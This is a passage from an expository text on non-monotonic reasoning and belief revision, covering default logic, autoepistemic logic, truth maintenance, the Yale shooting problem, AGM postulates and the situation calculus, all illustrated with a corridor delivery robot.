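A simpler definition, requiring only a minimal set that contains W, is closed under logic and respects the defaults, would allow unsupported beliefs, as Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007) show in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*. Suppose W is empty and the only default has no prerequisite, the consistency condition a and the conclusion b. The consequences of ¬a form such a minimal set because ¬a stops the default from applying, but nothing in the theory supports ¬a. Reiter's definition excludes this set because Γ builds up beliefs from W and never reaches ¬a.

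At 9:55 the corridor robot's W contains h and the conditional o → t, where t is "the trip takes four minutes". Every extension consists of the consequences of W together with the conclusions of some of the defaults. With one default, there are two candidates:

1. The consequences of W alone. This set doesn't contain ¬o, so the default applies and Γ adds o. The result differs from the guess, so this is not an extension.
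2. The consequences of W and o. The default applies again, and Γ returns the same set. This is the only extension, and it contains t.

Now suppose the robot accepts "the door is closed at ten" and adds ¬o to W. The candidates are the consequences of the new W, with or without o:

1. Without o, the set contains ¬o, so the default can't apply. Γ returns the same set, which is an extension.
2. With o, the set is inconsistent, so it contains every sentence, including ¬o. The default can't apply, and Γ returns only the consequences of W. This is not an extension.

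The robot has given up o and t, but it still accepts h and o → t. It worked out a new extension from a larger W, without deleting a belief at any step, and o and t aren't in the new extension.

### When defaults conflict

Adding ¬o to W is a poor way to record a sensor reading. W is for certainties, which no default can remove, and a "closed" reading may be wrong. The robot would do better to add only r, "the sensor read 'closed' at ten", and to use a second default, r : ¬o / ¬o.

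This gives it two extensions. In one, the robot believes the door is open, so it can't apply the sensor rule. In the other, it believes the door is closed, so it can't apply the rule about working hours. The standard example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, so Nixon is a pacifist in one extension and not in the other. *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) also uses this example.

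A cautious robot accepts only what is in every extension, so it draws no conclusion about the door and probably takes the detour. Researchers call this cautious approach sceptical inference, and they call accepting whatever is in at least one extension credulous inference. Reiter thought of default reasoning as choosing one extension and working within it until new information forces another choice. Hanks and McDermott find this idea appealing but impractical, because no general procedure can isolate a single extension.

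When two rules conflict, one is sometimes clearly better. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński point out in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning* that if all Quakers were Republicans, the rule about Quakers would be more specific and should take precedence. In Nixon's actual case, they think it more rational to apply neither rule, since at least one must be wrong and both may be.

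In the corridor, the probabilities are 68% to 32% in the sensor's favour, but a default cannot include a probability, so the designer has to write the preference in by hand, for example by changing the rule about working hours to h : (o and not r) / o. The robot can then no longer use that rule after a "closed" reading, and only the extension with the closed door remains. Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, found that such rewriting is often necessary, because rules that look fine in isolation interact badly. If the sensor then reads "open", the designer also needs an exception to the sensor rule and another rule to restore the belief that the door is open. The probability calculation needed no new rule for the second reading.

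A robot that reasons by default can also miss reasonable conclusions. Denecker and colleagues suppose that most Swedes are blond, that most Japanese people have black hair, and that Boris is either Swedish or Japanese. It seems reasonable to infer that Boris has blond or black hair, but the robot can't, because neither default applies unless it knows which nationality he is.

They trace these failures to a substitution that Reiter made at the start. He replaced "The door is open for most working hours", which is a claim about the door, with the rule that if it is working hours and nothing the robot accepts implies that the door is closed, then the door is open. This rule is partly a claim about the robot's own information. If the door is closed during a working-hours delivery and the robot hasn't yet found out, the rule is false, even though it is still true that the door is open for most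 working hours.

### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

*Semantical considerations on nonmonotonic logic* (Moore, 1985) treats this kind of self-description in a separate system, autoepistemic logic, which models an ideally rational agent reasoning about its own beliefs. If KA means "the agent believes A", the robot's rule becomes an ordinary sentence, (Kh and ¬K¬o) → o, which the robot can hold alongside h in its set I of initial beliefs.

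Moore's counterpart of an extension is a stable expansion, a set E that satisfies

E = Cn(I ∪ {KA : A ∈ E} ∪ {¬KA : A ∉ E}),

where Cn(X) is the set of everything that follows from X in propositional logic. The agent starts from its initial beliefs, adds a correct report of everything it believes and everything it doesn't, draws the consequences, and must end up with exactly the set it reported on. In the corridor, E contains h but not ¬o, so it contains Kh and ¬K¬o, and o follows. If the robot adds ¬o to I, then E contains K¬o and the rule no longer yields o.

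K resembles □ in that if A is in E, the agent believes that it believes A, just as PA proves □A whenever it proves A. But the agent also reports what it doesn't believe, whereas PA, if consistent, proves no sentence of the form ¬□A, even when A is "0 = 1". A contradiction proves everything, so PA proves □⊥ → □A. A PA proof of ¬□A would therefore yield a proof of ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, PA can't prove this if it is consistent.

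Because the autoepistemic agent has complete knowledge of its own beliefs, it also has a kind of self-trust that PA lacks. For any sentence A, if A is in E, then KA → A is in E because it follows from A. If A is not in E, then ¬KA is in E, and KA → A follows from that. So the agent accepts the whole soundness schema for its own beliefs. It may be mistaken, because it can still believe something false about the door.

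Löb's theorem isn't a problem here because the language of the logic can't express self-referential sentences. Suppose it could, and E contained the equivalence G ↔ ¬KG for some sentence G. If G is in E, then so are KG and ¬KG, a contradiction. If G is not in E, then ¬KG is in E, so G is too, which is also a contradiction. An agent whose language includes arithmetic and a formula for its own beliefs therefore can't have this complete self-knowledge and stay consistent.

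Self-trust has a different effect as an initial belief. If I contains only Kp → p, there are two stable expansions, one in which the agent doesn't believe p and one in which it believes p only because it believes p. With □ in place of K, the theory would have to prove p by Löb's theorem, but here the agent can also not believe p. In an example from Konolige, a researcher at SRI International, an agent believes that the copier is broken and that the copier is fine unless the agent believes the repairman has arrived. It infers that it must believe the repairman has arrived, but it has no grounds for that belief, so it has no stable expansion. If it also trusts its beliefs on this subject, it must conclude that he has arrived.

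Because Γ must derive every belief from W, default logic doesn't permit beliefs that support themselves in this way. Denecker and colleagues argue that Reiter's logic is a better account of Moore's idea than Moore's own logic.

### The cost of checking consistency

Neither logic gives a procedure for finding out what the agent doesn't believe. A stable expansion E by definition contains ¬KA for every A outside E. If the core includes arithmetic, no general procedure is possible.

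Suppose the robot's W includes the statement that the building's software will close the door if a certain program ever halts. If the program halts, the robot can prove this in PA by tracing the program's run, and can then derive ¬o. If the program runs forever, ¬o doesn't follow, and the default h : o / o applies. The robot has to know whether the program runs forever to know whether it may use the default, and Alan Turing showed that no single method can settle this for every program. Brewka and colleagues note that a sentence can follow from a default theory in first-order logic even though no algorithm can establish it. A working robot would have to spend a limited time searching for a proof of ¬o, apply the default if it found none, and withdraw the conclusion if a later search succeeded.

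In propositional logic, which has no quantifiers, every such question has a computable answer, but computing it can take a very long time. Georg Gottlob showed in 1992 that deciding whether a sentence is in at least one extension is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, and deciding whether it is in every extension is complete for Π₂ᵖ. Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A machine could solve a Σ₂ᵖ problem quickly if it could always guess correctly and then get instant answers to NP problems.

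A better theorem prover wouldn't remove this difficulty. As Brewka and colleagues explain, even if the robot could settle every question of classical consequence in a single step, it would still have to search through combinations of defaults, which is as hard as an NP-complete problem. Twenty defaults have over a million combinations. In return, a default theory can be exponentially shorter than a description of the same knowledge in classical logic.

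Default conclusions are also harder to check than proofs. The robot can check a proof by reading only its lines, but a default conclusion may depend on every rule the robot has, because an extension must apply every applicable default. Suppose a designer mistakenly enters the rule "if it is consistent to assume that the coffee machine works, conclude that it doesn't". Unless the robot has some other reason to think the machine is broken, its theory now has no extension. A sceptical robot, which accepts whatever belongs to every extension, would then accept every sentence about the door, because there is no extension that leaves any of them out.

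Designers can avoid this if they use only normal defaults, in which the consistency condition and the conclusion are the same. A theory of normal defaults always has an extension. Adding more normal defaults can enlarge an existing extension but never destroys one, so a credulous robot can find support for a conclusion without examining every rule. A sceptical robot can still lose conclusions. In the corridor, adding the sensor rule left the old extension in place but created another with a conflicting conclusion about the door.

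### Truth maintenance

Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979 makes retraction a matter of bookkeeping. Another program does the reasoning. Whenever that program draws a conclusion, it records which beliefs the conclusion needs present and which it needs absent. The truth maintenance system keeps a belief as long as at least one of its records is satisfied. The corridor robot might store these records:

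| Belief | Needs present | Needs absent |
|---|---|---|
| The door is open at ten | Ten o'clock falls in working hours | The door is closed at ten |
| The trip takes four minutes | The door is open at ten | Nothing |
| There is time for a second delivery | The trip takes four minutes | Nothing |
| The door is closed at ten | The sensor read "closed" | The sensor is faulty |

At 9:55 the robot holds the first three beliefs. At 10:00 the sensor reads "closed". The robot has no belief that the sensor is faulty, so it now believes the door is closed. The belief that the door is open was justified only while the robot did not believe it was closed, so the system withdraws it. The four-minute estimate then loses its support, followed by the belief that there is time for a second delivery. The robot keeps its belief about working hours, which depends on none of these.

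If a technician then reports that the sensor is faulty, the belief that the door is closed loses its support. The system restores the other three from the stored records, so the robot doesn't have to repeat the reasoning that led to them.

"Absent" here means only that the belief has no valid support in the current records, which the system can look up. The system doesn't have to show that no proof exists, so it avoids the impossible search that arises in arithmetic. But until the reasoning program detects the conflict, the robot may go on believing the door is open when its other beliefs imply that it is closed. Once the reasoning program reports a contradiction, Doyle's system follows the records back to the assumptions behind it and withdraws one of them.

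The system doesn't let beliefs support each other in a circle, but beliefs can still depend on each other's absence in a circle, which causes the same trouble as in default logic. If "open" requires the absence of "closed" and "closed" requires the absence of "open", there are two acceptable sets of beliefs. If a belief's only support is its own absence, there is no acceptable set.

### The Yale shooting problem

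Many researchers expected default reasoning to solve the frame problem, which is how to represent everything that an action leaves unchanged. After a robot moves a parcel, for example, the walls are the same colour and the lift is on the same floor. A designer would need an enormous number of axioms to state all such facts for every action. John McCarthy proposed a single rule instead: a fact that holds before an event also holds after it, unless the fact is abnormal with respect to that event. His method, called circumscription, assumes as few abnormalities as possible. The reasoner accepts whatever is true in every minimal model, where a model is minimal if no other model of the axioms has a proper subset of its abnormalities.

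Hanks and McDermott, who were both at Yale, tested this on a story with three events. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots a man with it. They used four axioms:

1. The man is alive at the start.
2. After loading, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded when someone shoots, the man is dead afterwards, and his being alive is abnormal with respect to the shot.
4. If a fact holds before an event and isn't abnormal with respect to it, the fact holds afterwards.

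The man should die. But the axioms have two minimal models:

| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The one abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended model | Loaded, alive | Loaded, alive | Dead | Being alive, at the shot |
| Unwanted model | Loaded, alive | Unloaded, alive | Alive | Being loaded, during the wait |

In the unwanted model, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. We can reach this model by reasoning backwards. If nothing abnormal happens to the man when the gun is fired, then by axiom 3 the gun wasn't loaded. It was loaded before the wait, so by axiom 4 it must have become unloaded during the wait. Each model has exactly one abnormality, so counting abnormalities doesn't rule out the unwanted model either. A reasoner that accepts only what is true in both models concludes that the man is alive after the wait and either alive or dead after the shot.

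The same problem would affect a robot that unlocks a door with its card, waits for someone to pass and then pushes. It couldn't conclude that the door opens, because in one minimal model the door locks again during the wait.

The Nixon example has two extensions because two rules conflict. The shooting story has only one rule, that facts persist, but assuming that one fact persists forces the reasoner to conclude that another doesn't. Hanks and McDermott obtained the same two outcomes in Reiter's logic and in a logic that McDermott had helped to design, so the problem was not specific to circumscription. A reasoner can't decide which change to accept by minimising change alone. People prefer the intended model because they know what shooting does and know of nothing during the wait that would unload the gun.

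Yoav Shoham responded with a logic that makes its assumptions in order of time, so that abnormalities happen as late as possible. The gun then stays loaded through the wait, and the man dies. Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription so that a designer could state the same preference as a formula. Preferring late changes works for prediction but can go wrong in explanation. A robot that leaves a door open at nine and finds it closed at ten would conclude, without evidence, that someone closed it just before ten.

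Baker and Ginsberg took another approach in *Temporal Projection and Explanation* (1989). They held that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on the history that led to it. Other researchers replaced minimisation with successor state axioms, which list, for each fact, every action that can change it.

Hanks and McDermott had a more general complaint about the repairs. Circumscription was attractive because one simple method would pick out the right conclusions, whatever the subject. If a designer has to discover the right preference for each subject and then find a formula to express it, the preference is the real theory of the reasoning, and the formula adds little.

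### Whether this is logic

David Israel had earlier attacked the whole project in *What's Wrong with Non-Monotonic Logic?* (1980), arguing that the project's motivation confuses questions about proof with questions about knowledge. In his view, logic determines what follows from premises, but whether the robot should believe its sensor is a question about evidence, which a rule of inference cannot answer. The robot therefore needs a good policy for managing its beliefs, and ordinary logic can stay as it is. Loui thought Israel's remarks immoderate but took his advice to look to philosophers of science for an account of how people adopt and revise beliefs. Perlis used an idea of Israel's to argue that default reasoners end up with inconsistent beliefs.

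Nutter, in *What Else Is Wrong with Non-Monotonic Logics?*, added that these systems lose the distinction between a fully justified inference and a reasonable presumption. The corridor robot's extension has this fault because it contains both h, which the robot treats as certain, and o, which it only presumes, without marking the difference. A truth maintenance system keeps the distinction because its records show which beliefs depend on the absence of others.

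Israel's objection seems partly right. In default logic, once the robot has determined which consistency conditions hold, its defaults work as ordinary inference rules, and the rest is a monotonic derivation. All the non-monotonicity comes from determining those conditions. Denecker and colleagues likewise deny that the inferences in Reiter's logic are defeasible. When the robot wrongly concludes that the door is open, it has reasoned correctly from the false premise that the door is open unless the robot has information to the contrary.

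The formal systems are still useful, though. Moore's logic can be read as a reply to Israel, since it too is about an agent's beliefs, and it specifies exactly which sets of beliefs an ideal agent may hold. Without such a standard, nobody can tell whether a program correctly follows a policy for managing beliefs. The disagreement is also partly about labels, because logicians later found ways to translate between default inference and belief revision.

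## An agent that revises its theory

A robot that reasons by default never deletes a belief, but adds premises and works out a new extension each time. Alternatively, a robot can replace one theory with another according to rules. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) gave these rules their standard form, which researchers call AGM, in *On the logic of theory change*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Alchourrón and Makinson came to the subject from changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors from conditional sentences.

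### Expansion, contraction and revision

An AGM agent holds a belief set K, a set of sentences that already contains everything that follows from it. If Cn(X) is the set of all consequences of X, then K = Cn(K). Nobody has drawn every consequence of what they believe, so Isaac Levi suggested reading K as what the agent is committed to believing, whether or not it has thought of it. The consequence relation stays monotonic. All the retraction happens in the operations that take the agent from one belief set to the next:

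- Expansion, K + p, adds p and whatever then follows. It removes nothing, so the result may be inconsistent.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply p. It adds nothing.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever has to go to keep the result consistent.

The Levi identity defines revision as contraction followed by expansion: K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p. To accept that the door is closed, the robot first stops believing that the door is open, which leaves the robot with no opinion, and then adds the belief that the door is closed.

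Revision has six basic postulates and two supplementary ones, which are the last two in the table:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | The result is a belief set |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | The agent accepts the new sentence |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | Revision adds nothing that expansion wouldn't |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p | If p doesn't contradict K, nothing goes |
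| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K * p | Only a contradictory input gives a contradictory result |
| Extensionality | If p and q are equivalent, K * p = K * q | Wording makes no difference |
| Superexpansion | K * (p and q) ⊆ (K * p) + q | Learning p and q together adds nothing beyond revising by p and then adding q |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K * p, then (K * p) + q ⊆ K * (p and q) | If q is compatible with K * p, learning both together also loses nothing |

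The postulates don't determine which old beliefs an agent should drop. They even allow it to forget everything except the consequences of the new sentence whenever that sentence contradicts K. A robot that revised its beliefs this way would lose its floor plan if it found a door closed that it had believed was open.

### Ranking the worlds

Suppose the robot believes that the door is open, that the sensor is working, and that a working sensor reads "closed" exactly when the door is closed. Together, these beliefs imply that the sensor won't read "closed". If it then does, the reading is consistent with any two of the beliefs but not with all three.

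To choose, the robot can rank the possible worlds by how far-fetched they are, giving 0 to the worlds that fit everything it believes. In worlds G and H, the sensor works but points at the wrong door.

| World | Door | Sensor | Reads "closed" | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Open | Working | No | 0 |
| B | Closed | Working | Yes | 1 |
| C | Open | Faulty | Yes | 2 |
| D | Open | Faulty | No | 2 |
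| E | Closed | Faulty | Yes | 3 |
| F | Closed | Faulty | No | 3 |
| G | Open | Working | Yes | 4 |
| H | Closed | Working | No | 4 |

At the start the robot believes whatever is true in A. To revise by "the sensor read 'closed'", it takes the lowest-ranked world with that reading, which is B, and believes whatever is true there. It gives up the belief that the door is open and keeps its other two beliefs.

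The Levi identity gives the same result in two steps. Contraction adds world B to world A as a possibility, so the robot now believes only what is true in both worlds, namely that the sensor is working and that it reads "closed" if and only if the door is closed. Expansion by the reading then eliminates A.

With a different ranking, the robot would give up a different belief. If C had rank 1 and B rank 2, the robot would conclude that the sensor was faulty and still believe that the door was open. If B and C both had rank 1, it would believe only that either the door is closed or the sensor is faulty, but not both.

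The ranking also determines how firmly the robot holds each belief. A belief's firmness is the rank of the most plausible world in which it is false. This rank is 1 for the belief that the door is open, 2 for the belief that the sensor works and 4 for the general rule about sensors. Gärdenfors called the ordering of beliefs by firmness epistemic entrenchment, and proposed that an agent should usually give up single facts before laws of nature, because laws explain more.

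Adam Grove proved in 1988 that a revision satisfies all eight postulates if and only if some ranking of this kind produces it. *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald, 2021) extended this kind of result to every logic with an ordinary monotonic consequence relation. In some of these logics, the preferences can run in a circle, so numbers cannot represent them. This never happens in a logic that can express "or", which includes the robot's logic.

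But someone has to supply the ranking. Dalal (1988) proposed generating it automatically by counting how many basic facts differ from what the agent believed. This works badly in the corridor. World G differs from A only in the reading, while B and C each differ in two facts, so the robot would conclude that its sensor points at the wrong door, giving up its most general belief to keep two particular ones. As in the Yale shooting problem, counting changes fails because it ignores which changes are likely.

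The earlier frequencies support ranking B below C, since most "closed" readings occur when the door is closed. The ranking keeps the order but not the size of the difference, so the robot fully believes that the door is closed, but it can still give up that belief later. An agent that assigns probability 1 to the door being closed can't do this by Bayes' rule, which never lowers a probability of 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2023 result by Sven Ove Hansson that connects the two approaches. If probabilities may differ infinitesimally from 1, and such near-certainties count as full beliefs, then for consistent inputs the possible changes in full belief are exactly the AGM revisions.

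### Building arithmetic into the consequence relation

An AGM agent can't give up every belief. Every belief set contains Cn(∅), the sentences that follow from no premises, and contraction has to succeed only for sentences outside Cn(∅). Cn(∅) normally contains only the truths of logic. A designer who wants to protect a larger core can enlarge the consequence relation. Let Cn_PA(X) be everything that follows in first-order logic from PA together with X. Then Cn_PA(∅) is the set of PA's theorems, and no contraction or revision can remove any of them.

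This relation meets AGM's requirements:

- Every member of X follows from PA and X.
- Adding sentences to X never invalidates a proof, so the relation is monotonic.
- Drawing consequences from consequences yields nothing new, because one can join the proofs together.
- It includes classical logic.

The standard constructions need two more properties. Whatever follows from X must follow from finitely many members of X, which holds because a proof has finitely many lines. And if q follows from X together with p, then p → q must follow from X, which holds by the deduction theorem of first-order logic.

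The drawback of this protection is that "consistent" in the Consistency postulate now means "consistent with PA". If the robot receives a garbled message saying that 7 × 8 = 54, Success requires it to accept the message, and since it can't give up the multiplication table, it ends up believing every sentence. Makinson's screened revision avoids this by accepting an input only if it is compatible with a set of core beliefs. That means abandoning Success, which is the most disputed of the basic postulates anyway.

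If the core, PA, is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem the sentence "PA is consistent" is not in Cn_PA(∅), so the robot can hold it as an ordinary, retractable belief. Suppose an engineer then mistakenly reports that PA is inconsistent. The robot accepts the report, and its beliefs stay consistent because PA can't refute it, even though they now include the claim that PA proves a contradiction. The robot goes on using PA despite this belief, because none of its operations can remove PA. If PA really were inconsistent, every belief set would contain every sentence, and no revision could restore consistency.

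### Why no program can carry out the revision

If the core includes arithmetic, the robot can't always find out whether a new sentence contradicts what it believes. The example of the building's software showed that default reasoning has no general algorithm, and it also shows that revision has none. Suppose K consists of the consequences of PA and o, "the door is open at ten", and the robot learns p, "if program e ever halts, the door is closed at ten".

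1. If e halts, PA proves that it halts. The robot must accept p and stay consistent, so it ends up believing ¬o.
2. If e never halts, PA does not prove that it halts, and p is compatible with K. By Vacuity, the robot keeps o.
3. Suppose some program could always write down axioms for K * p. A search through the consequences of PA and those axioms would eventually reach either o or ¬o, and never both, which would reveal whether e halts.
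4. By Turing's result, no program can do this for every e.

So no program can carry out any revision of K that satisfies the basic postulates. The same is true of contraction, because the Levi identity defines revision by p as contraction by ¬p followed by the addition of p, and adding p to a list of axioms is trivial.

Weaker logics have a milder version of the problem. In *Effective AGM Belief Contraction*, Klumpp and Ribeiro (2024) studied a broad class of logics in which a program can decide whether two sentences are equivalent. They showed that if a belief set contains infinitely many sentences with different meanings, some of its contractions are uncomputable even though they satisfy every postulate. Such a belief set contains an infinite family of sentences that the agent can put in any order of priority, and each order gives a different contraction. Because there are more orders than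 programs, some of these contractions have no program that computes them. Restricting which belief sets the agent may hold doesn't help unless each one distinguishes only finitely many sentences.

But some contractions in these logics are computable. Klumpp and Ribeiro construct an infinite class of them for linear temporal logic, which describes events along an endless timeline and can state, for example, that the door will open infinitely often. A designer using that logic has to take care to choose a computable contraction, but no such contraction exists for a designer who builds in PA.

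### Finite belief bases

A real robot can't store an infinite belief set, but it can store a finite list of sentences, called a belief base, and treat its other beliefs as derived from that list. To contract by a sentence, it finds the largest parts of the list that don't imply that sentence and keeps only the sentences shared by all the parts it prefers.

In the corridor example, the belief base contains the belief that the door is open, the belief that the sensor works, and the rule about sensors. No two of these imply that the sensor won't read "closed". If the robot prefers the pair that leaves out the open door, it keeps that pair, adds the reading, and derives that the door is closed.

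Two bases can have the same consequences and still give different results when revised. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support it and that Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. Both then learn that the party won't support the subsidy. Abe still expects Ms Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

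Bases also avoid the most disputed postulate for contraction, Recovery, which requires that removing a belief and then adding it back restores everything lost. Someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source then confirms that she had a child. Under Recovery, the beliefs that she had a son and that she had a daughter both return. The original belief set included "if she had a child, she had a son and a daughter", only because this follows from those two beliefs, and the contraction kept it. A base that lists the two beliefs separately does not contain this conditional, so neither belief returns.

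With PA in the background, consistency is undecidable even for a finite base, as in the door example, which starts from a single entry. But a finite base still lets the robot act before it knows whether its beliefs are consistent. If a belief set becomes inconsistent, it contains every sentence, so the agent can't tell what it used to believe. An inconsistent base is still a particular list, so the robot can add a new sentence at once, search for contradictions as time allows, and repair the list when it finds one. In semi-revision, the repair may remove the new sentence instead of an old one, which suits a sensor better than Success does. Until the robot finds a contradiction, it must avoid drawing arbitrary conclusions from it, even though classical logic allows them.

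### Wrong about the door, or behind the times

In the examples so far, the robot was wrong about a door that had not moved. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, reserve "revision" for taking in new information about a static world. They use "update" for changing beliefs to match a world that has changed, perhaps through the robot's own actions, and argue that the AGM postulates need drastic changes to describe updates.

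Suppose the robot knows that exactly one of two doors, east and west, is open. If someone tells it that the east door is open, it should conclude that the west door is closed. If someone instead tells it that a person has just opened the east door, it should conclude nothing about the west door, which may have been the open one before.

To revise, the robot keeps only the possible worlds in which the east door is open, which leaves the one where only the east door is open. To update, it takes each possible world separately and changes it just enough to open the east door. The world in which only the east door was open stays as it is, and the world in which only the west door was open becomes one with both open. The robot then has no opinion about the west door. Updating breaks Vacuity, because "the east door is open" didn't contradict anything the robot believed, yet the robot lost the belief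 that only one door is open.

A robot that sees the door open at 9:55 and closed at 10:00 has to decide whether its first look was mistaken or somebody has closed the door since. Timestamps let it state both hypotheses, but to choose between them it still needs to know how often the sensor errs and how often people close doors. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, describe both revision and update in a single framework with time and plausibility. They find that Katsuno and Mendelzon's update depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI.

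### Revising more than once

The AGM postulates govern a single revision. After the "closed" reading the robot has a new belief set, but the postulates don't say how to rank the worlds for the next input. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four more postulates in 1997:

- If q implies p, then revising by p and then q gives the same result as revising by q alone.
- If q contradicts p, the result is again the same as revising by q alone.
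- If revising by q alone would leave the agent believing p, so does revising by p and then q.
- If revising by q alone would not leave the agent believing ¬p, neither does revising by p and then q.

Learning p must not change how the p-worlds are ranked among themselves or how the other worlds are ranked among themselves, and it must not lower any p-world relative to a world where p is false. Revision now applies to the whole ranking. Two robots with identical beliefs may rank the remaining worlds differently, and then the same news affects them differently. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) notes that the extra postulates also rule out the robot that forgets its floor plan.

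They still leave a lot of freedom. *Iterated belief revision* (2025) compares many methods, including three that the corridor can illustrate. Natural revision moves only the most plausible p-worlds to the front. Lexicographic revision moves all the p-worlds ahead of all the others. Restrained revision moves the most plausible ones to the front and otherwise uses p only to break ties. Suppose the robot has revised by its "closed" reading and then hears from a trusted porter that the door is open:

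| Method | Order after the reading | Belief after the porter's report |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | B, A, C and D tied, E and F tied, G and H tied | A: the sensor works and never read "closed" |
| Restrained | B, A, C, D, E, F, G, H | A: the sensor works and never read "closed" |
| Lexicographic | B, C, E, G, A, D, F, H | C: the sensor read "closed" and is faulty |

Only the robot that uses lexicographic revision remembers its own reading. This method suits a record of what the sensor did, which the robot has little reason to doubt. But it would be far too trusting of rumours about the door, because it would rank every world that fits the latest rumour above every world that doesn't.

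The extra postulates can't fix the problem with Success. Suppose the robot enters each reading directly as a claim about the door. After "closed" and then "open", it returns to believing the door is open, which matches the probability calculation, where the two readings cancel. But after three "closed" readings and then one "open" reading, Success still requires it to believe the door is open, even though the probability that it is open is about 2.4%. The robot needs either to record each reading as a sensor report, not as a claim about the door, or to let evidence accumulate.

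Over many inputs, revision can become as complicated as any computation. *Iterated Belief Change, Computationally* (2022) shows how to encode a Turing machine in a revision operator, even one that satisfies Darwiche and Pearl's postulates. A designer therefore has no general method for predicting which beliefs a long series of revisions will produce.

### Revision as non-monotonic inference

Makinson and Gärdenfors found that a revision policy and a non-monotonic logic are two descriptions of the same behaviour. For a fixed K, p |~ q means that q belongs to K * p. In the corridor, "the sensor read 'closed'" |~ "the door is closed". If we add "the sensor is faulty" to the premise, the lowest-ranked world that satisfies it is C, and the conclusion no longer follows.

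The postulates become rules of inference. Success becomes p |~ p, and subexpansion becomes a limited form of monotonicity: if p |~ q, then (p and x) |~ q, unless p |~ ¬x. So adding x to p can remove a conclusion only if the agent, given p, already expected x to be false. *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* proves that every AGM revision of a fixed K yields a relation of this kind, which logicians call rational.

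This partly settles Israel's complaint that retraction belongs to a policy for managing beliefs and not to logic. For a single revision, the designer can build the policy on top of ordinary logic or build the non-monotonic relation directly, and the robot will draw the same conclusions. The translation does not extend to a series of revisions, because each revision changes K and its ranking, and the relation changes with them.

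### Conditionals and the Ramsey test

An agent might want to hold beliefs about its own revision policy. It can express them as conditionals, using a test Frank Ramsey suggested. To decide whether to believe "if p, then q", the agent supposes p, adjusts its other beliefs, and checks whether it then believes q. In AGM terms, the conditional p ⇒ q belongs to K if and only if q belongs to K * p.

Such a conditional isn't true merely because its condition is false, but it doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem if the agent's theory is the protected core. In that problem, the theory proves which note the agent takes. If it proves that the agent takes the $5, then "I take the $10" contradicts the core, and supposing it yields every conclusion. If the agent could instead give up its belief about its choice and keep its belief about the payout, it could suppose that it takes the $10 and conclude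 that it would get $10.

Gärdenfors proved in 1986 that the Ramsey test also conflicts with the postulates. Suppose the robot has a parcel with a smudged label, and for all it knows the office number is 1, 2 or 3. Let K be its belief set.

1. Add "1 or 2" to K and then revise by "2 or 3". The two are compatible, so by Vacuity the robot keeps both and concludes that the number is 2.
2. By the Ramsey test, K + "1 or 2" already contained "if 2 or 3, then 2".
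3. By the same reasoning, K + "1 or 3" contained "if 2 or 3, then 3".
4. "1" implies both "1 or 2" and "1 or 3", so K + "1" includes both of those belief sets and contains both conditionals.
5. By the Ramsey test again, revising K + "1" by "2 or 3" makes the robot believe that the number is 2 and that it is 3.
6. That is a contradiction, but "2 or 3" is consistent, so the Consistency postulate forbids it.

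The problem arises at line 4. A robot that has settled on office 1 has no reason to believe "if it's 2 or 3, it's 2". It should have given up that conditional when it learned "1", but expansion never removes beliefs. Contraction has the opposite defect, because it isn't supposed to add beliefs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a hotel guest who stops believing that his neighbour is deaf comes to believe that playing the trumpet at night would keep the neighbour awake.

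Hans Rott proposed giving up the Ramsey test. Levi kept it as a standard for accepting conditionals but denied that conditionals belong in the belief set K. The encyclopedia reports that no solution is generally accepted. If a designer follows Levi, the ranking stays outside K, and the robot acts on a revision policy but has no beliefs about it.

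## A robot whose changing beliefs are described in a monotonic logic

A robot can also avoid contradicting itself by specifying when each sentence holds. "The door is open" becomes "the door is open after these actions", which doesn't conflict with a later sentence about a different moment. The situation calculus, which John McCarthy proposed in 1963, does this within classical logic. Researchers have since used it to describe robots that revise their beliefs, and their work is the best evidence that retracting a belief requires no special logic.

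### The door and its history

A situation is a history of actions. S0 is the initial situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. For example, after the robot drives up the corridor and then looks at the door, the situation is do(look, do(drive, S0)). A fact that can change, such as whether the door is open, is called a fluent and takes a situation as its argument, as in Open(s).

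The corridor door needs one axiom:

Open(do(a, s)) ↔ a = open-door or (Open(s) and a ≠ close-door)

The door is open after an action if and only if the action opened it, or it was already open and the action didn't close it. Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, proposed an axiom of this form, called a successor state axiom, for every fluent.

Suppose the robot drives. Other axioms state that driving, opening the door and closing it are different actions, so the door's axiom reduces to Open(do(drive, s)) ↔ Open(s), and the door stays as it was. The proof uses no default. Likewise, in the Yale shooting story, waiting isn't on the list of actions that unload a gun, so the gun stays loaded and the shot kills the man.

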